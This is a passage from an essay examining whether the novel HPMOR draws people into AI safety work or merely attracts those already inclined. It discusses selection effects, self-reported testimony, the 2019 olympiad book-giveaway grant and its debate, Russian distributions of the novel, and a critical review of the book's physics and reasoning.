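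Joseph has since criticised the community in public, but she still says she loved HPMOR. Most people who praise the book are still members of the community it led them to and have reason to be grateful for the introduction. Joseph has much less reason to flatter it, which makes her account useful.

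## Whether the novel changes readers or finds people already inclined

Joseph's remark that HPMOR appeals to smart outsiders fits two explanations of why so many of its readers enter AI safety. The novel may influence some readers, changing what they believe, want or do, when they would otherwise have done something else. Or there may be a selection effect, in which the novel attracts people who were already likely to enter the field and would have done so anyway through Bostrom, a university group or a friend.

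Both explanations predict that many researchers will have read and loved the book, and that readers will enter the field far more often than the general public, so the census shares can't distinguish them. Only a comparison between readers and similar people who never came across the novel can do that. Readers should enter the field more often than those non-readers if the novel influences people, and at the same rate if the pattern is entirely due to selection.

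Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 people who read the novel go into AI safety, compared with 8 of 1,000 similar people who don't read it. The novel has added two researchers. But all ten readers may sincerely say they entered the field because of it, and no one, including the readers themselves, can tell which two would not have entered otherwise. If all ten do credit the novel, counting their accounts would overstate its effect fivefold.

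Comparing readers with the general public would exaggerate the novel's effect much more. If one person in 100,000 works on AI safety (also an invented figure), the rate among readers is a thousand times higher. In this example, a factor of 800 comes from differences between the general public and people who choose to read a 660,000-word novel about a boy doing experiments, and only a factor of 1.25 comes from reading it.

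Even the fair comparison is hard to make. With 1,000 people in each group, chance could easily produce a count of 10 in one and 8 in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 0.8%, a researcher would need about 35,000 people in each group.

Both explanations can be true. A book might affect only people who were already inclined toward AI safety, as Morrison's account suggests. It might lead people to enter the field sooner without increasing the number who eventually do, which would still matter to someone like Turner, who counts four years as wasted. It might also discourage some readers from entering, in which case the two extra researchers could be three gained and one lost.

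### What people say about their own past

Habryka and Scott Alexander both put the novel's readership in the hundreds of thousands. Most of these readers presumably went on with what they were doing, and hardly any of them have written about the novel not changing their careers. Soares did write "Nothing came of it", but he wrote about it only because something eventually did come of it.

Memory is another problem. Anyone explaining a career has to start somewhere, and a novel at 14 makes a better opening than a series of internship applications. The novel's part grew between Nanda's two interviews. People can at least remember the order in which things happened to them. They can't remember what would have happened otherwise, so when they say "because of HPMOR" they are partly guessing. (Harms was unusually frank about this in the case of *Dune*.)

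These errors mostly exaggerate the novel's influence, but embarrassment leads people to understate it. Alexander gives the best-known example in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He writes that he still meets bright young MIT students who work on AI safety. When he asks them in public why, they say something about their advisor, but later, in private, "they admit it was the fanfic".

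When Yudkowsky began the novel, he was almost the only person working full-time on AI safety, and Alexander was one of many who gently suggested that the novel might not be the best use of his time. Alexander now thinks he was completely wrong and that the novel probably bought Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor".

If the students are telling the truth in private, public testimony leaves out some of the people the novel brought in, and the interviews in *How to become an AI safety researcher* could have missed them too. But Alexander doesn't say how many students there were, and his tone is plainly playful. The private answer also relies on memory, which may be faulty. It may suit its listener as much as the public answer does, since a student has little reason to be shy about HPMOR with a famous rationalist blogger. Both answers could also be true, if the novel made the students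 want to do the work and the advisor gave them the work to do.

### The 2019 grant

Some people have believed in the novel's influence enough to pay for copies to give away. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which gives donors' money to projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give the novel to contestants at two competitions, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv that year and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Saint Petersburg in 2020. The money was meant for about 650 people, at up to $43 each for a set of four hardbacks.

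Habryka, one of the Fund's managers, wrote the case for it. He said a substantial number of the community's leading people had entered it after feeling a deep connection to HPMOR, and credited the book with much of their approach to the long-term future. They included some of the Fund's managers and some of that round's grant recipients. Turner received $30,000 in the same round for his doctoral research. The people Habryka described correspond to the ten in the invented example, but he gave no estimate of the eight.

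He thought olympiad contestants were an excellent audience because they are very intelligent, still young enough to change direction, and mostly haven't chosen a university yet. He had met similar teenagers at SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted students, and found them altruistic and ambitious to improve their own thinking. In the discussion, someone cited a finding by Agarwal and Gaule (2018) that IMO gold medallists are 50 times more likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, than PhD graduates of the top ten American programmes. These are good reasons to want such people working on a hard problem, but they also mean that impressive careers will follow such a giveaway whether or not anyone reads the books.

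Habryka called the team the weakest part of his argument, because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured because he believed the team was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind the large Russian printing of the novel. Mikhail Samin, who ran that printing, has since said that there was no such coordination and that the grant surprised him.

The grant recommendation caused a long argument on the EA Forum. The most detailed critic wrote that the grant "feels right but lacks evidence and careful analysis". The critic pointed out that there were cheaper books actually about EA for bringing olympiad winners into the movement, and that a link to Peter Singer's TED talk would cost nothing. The critic also argued that olympiad winners were the teenagers who least needed to be taught reasoning.

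Habryka replied that he wasn't aiming to recruit the contestants, and that trying to persuade high-school students to join a community would be wrong. He wanted them to think better and to consider the long-term future. From what he had seen at SPARC, winning olympiads didn't give people the kind of judgement he had in mind. The cheaper books weren't an alternative, because the organisers wouldn't have handed out advocacy as a prize, whereas some of them had read HPMOR and liked it. He thought that without the grant the contestants would get no books.

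This answer justifies the choice of book well, but is less convincing on whether to send one at all. It also differs a little from Yagudin's application, which described establishing "initial contact" between the EA or rationalist communities and about 650 gifted students. On evidence, Habryka said that grantmakers should back whatever they think will work best, even when they can't easily communicate all their reasons. That is a reasonable policy for a fund that takes risks, but it gave the critic nothing to check.

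One commenter estimated that a set of the books weighed about two kilograms and thought it would be a nuisance to receive unasked. Another suggested sending only the first 17 chapters, which already existed as a booklet. Habryka replied that he had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the novel if he had sent a link or lent only the first few chapters. This was the closest anyone in the argument came to estimating what would have happened otherwise, though it concerned whether people read the book, not what they did afterwards.

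Whether $43 a set is cheap depends heavily on that missing comparison. With the invented numbers, and assuming that everyone reads the gift, 1,000 sets would cost $43,000. That is $4,300 for each of the ten researchers who credit the book, but $21,500 for each of the two it added. Many funders would pay either price. But if the novel added nobody, the same ten researchers would still credit it, even though the money had only given people a book they enjoyed.

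One objection was that some recipients would find the novel badly written, or be put off by fan fiction, and think less of EA. Habryka expected little damage, because the books would carry no significant EA branding and many olympiad contestants already knew the novel. One commenter thought publishing the reasons for the giveaway was riskier than the giveaway itself, and said such a grant should be made privately or not at all.

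The Fund never paid. The April post, which is still online, includes the $28,000 in a total of $923,150, with a note that every grant still needed approval from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The final list, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), totals $875,150. The $48,000 difference equals Yagudin's grant plus one other for $20,000. A private donor had decided to fund Yagudin's project before CEA reached a decision. The list doesn't record how many books reached contestants. The plan for 2020 can't have gone ahead as written, because the pandemic meant contestants sat the olympiad remotely instead of in Saint Petersburg.

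The dispute outlasted the grant. When someone later asked Alexander to fund copies for students in Bangalore, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a surprising number of people enter the movement through the novel, and that somebody had calculated that giving it away was a very cheap way to grow the movement. He still declined because people had been angry the last time and "I hate when people get angry at me". He offered to pay afterwards if another funder took the risk and someone produced evidence that the project had worked.

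It is hard to learn from a giveaway whether the novel changes its readers. In *Let the kids read, we need to raise the sanity waterline*, posted on Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects, an organiser in India asked for a grant to print more copies of the novel. The organiser had noticed that most people who love the novel wish they had found its ideas earlier, but this observation leaves out readers who don't love it. In a later update, the organiser reported handing out 101 books at two technical institutes in Delhi and asked for advice on how to measure the impact and what to put in a survey. The books were given out at talks on the risks from AI, where the organiser also described training programmes that students could join. If one of those students becomes a safety researcher, no survey question will separate the effect of the novel from that of the talk.

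### The Russian olympiad winners

Samin's giveaway, which people often confuse with Yagudin's, is much larger and used no EA money. About 11,000 of the 21,000 crowdfunded copies went to the campaign's backers. In December 2022, Samin began sending others to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry who had asked for them. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, Samin wrote that he also hoped to reach students finishing a machine-learning course at Yandex, the Russian technology company, so that more people in a position to help prevent an AI arms race would know about the danger.

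By January 2025 about 1,500 winners had received the novel, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Samin (2025) explained in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that he had their contact details but no time to use them, and that everyone else in the Russian-speaking EA community was busy. The only follow-up had been an email about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, to some recipients who were still at school. A couple of them became fellows. Samin thought that someone who understood AI risk and spoke Russian should go through the list and offer promising people a call. He also had 6,000 sets of the novel left and no good idea what to do with them.

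His belief that a phone call was the missing step suggests he thinks the book alone is not enough. Nanda also accepted the arguments years before acting on them, and a call helped him too. If many recipients also needed a call, the novel would explain only part of what they did next.

Two IMO medallists replied to the post. One had gone into AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier, and found the plan extremely reasonable. The other doubted that olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience, and saw no value in giving the novel to potential researchers. Samin had the impression that almost everyone of Russian origin now working on AI safety had entered the field because of the novel. If that is roughly right, the novel may have had more influence in Russia than in Britain or America, because Russian teenagers had fewer other routes into the field. But Samin gave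 no count, and someone who has spent years distributing the book will hear from a lot of people who liked it.

*What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR? Our data*, which Samin published on 1 May 2026, reports recipients' opinions of the novel. High ratings from this group would make it more plausible that the novel influenced readers, but they couldn't show that it had changed anyone's career. The recipients had asked for the book, usually after seeing recommendations from critics and science writers, and some had already read it and wanted a copy to keep. People who enjoyed a 2,000-page novel are also more likely to answer questions about it than people who gave up in the first volume.

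Even if every winner responded, their ratings of HPMOR wouldn't show whether it changed what they went on to do. A winner could give it the top rating and become a banker, or find it tiresome and go into AI safety because of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about controlling AI, which Samin often sent in the same parcel. The natural comparison would be with winners who asked for the novel and didn't get it, but Samin had 6,000 sets to spare and no reason to turn anyone away.

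### Skill or motivation

If the novel changes people, it could make them better at reasoning, or make them want to reason well and do something important. Habryka's case for the grant relied on both. He argued that readers spend a long time following the thoughts of someone who forms a hypothesis, makes a prediction and drops the hypothesis when the prediction fails. The research on biases, genetics and probability comes up because the characters need it to solve their problems, so it doesn't feel like a lecture. Yudkowsky also built the plot so that readers could work it out before the end, and many did.

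In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 gave the novel one and a half stars out of five and disputed nearly all of this. According to su3su2u1, most of the novel's scientific references are wrong, so a reader who doesn't look them up will learn dozens of false things.

The main example comes from the second chapter, when Professor McGonagall turns into a cat. Harry protests that she has violated conservation of energy, that the quantum Hamiltonian (the mathematical object that represents a system's energy) implies this law, and that rejecting it destroys unitarity and allows signals faster than light. But unitarity only means that the probabilities of all possible outcomes always add up to one. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics do not change over time, as the mathematician Emmy Noether proved. If the laws did change, energy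 might not be conserved, but the probabilities could still add up to one.

su3su2u1 is right about that. The review is less fair in complaining that Harry had shrugged off levitation a moment earlier, although it breaks the same law. Lifting a man by a metre takes less than a thousand joules, which a witch might be getting from somewhere. The mass that goes missing when a woman becomes a small cat is equivalent to several billion billion joules, and Harry is entitled to find that more upsetting.

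The novel's physics errors matter less than the criticism of Harry's method. su3su2u1 finds that, although the novel talks a lot about experiments, Harry solves most of his problems by looking at things, thinking hard and knowing the answer. This should work especially badly for him, because everything he learned before the age of eleven came from a world he believed had no magic, so his snap judgements about Hogwarts should often be wrong. In the novel they usually turn out right, but a reader who copied the habit would mostly learn overconfidence.

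The plot puzzles are a better defence, because a reader who tries to solve one can fail. su3su2u1 objects that the novel never states most of the rules of its magic. In the contest over Harry's escape, readers' solutions and Yudkowsky's own all depended on some power whose limits were unclear. That makes the contest poor training in deduction, though it may still be decent practice at persisting with a problem that looks hopeless.

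There is little evidence here that the novel teaches skill. Habryka describes what it contains and why that ought to help, but nobody in the dispute had tested readers before and after. The case that it motivates readers is stronger, and su3su2u1 unintentionally adds to it by conceding that anyone who researched every reference would learn a lot. Doing so would take a motivated reader, such as Turner, who asked for only science books for Christmas. Samin, who has given away more copies than anyone else discussed here, agreed with a commenter that most of the impact comes from "a fun attraction to adjacent ideas" and not from what the book itself communicates.

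su3su2u1 also saw readers responding at the time, with no years of memory in between. In the comments on one chapter, some of them were talking about giving money to MIRI, and su3su2u1 longed to talk them out of "a poor financial decision". Some may have been Yudkowsky's supporters before they read a word of the novel.
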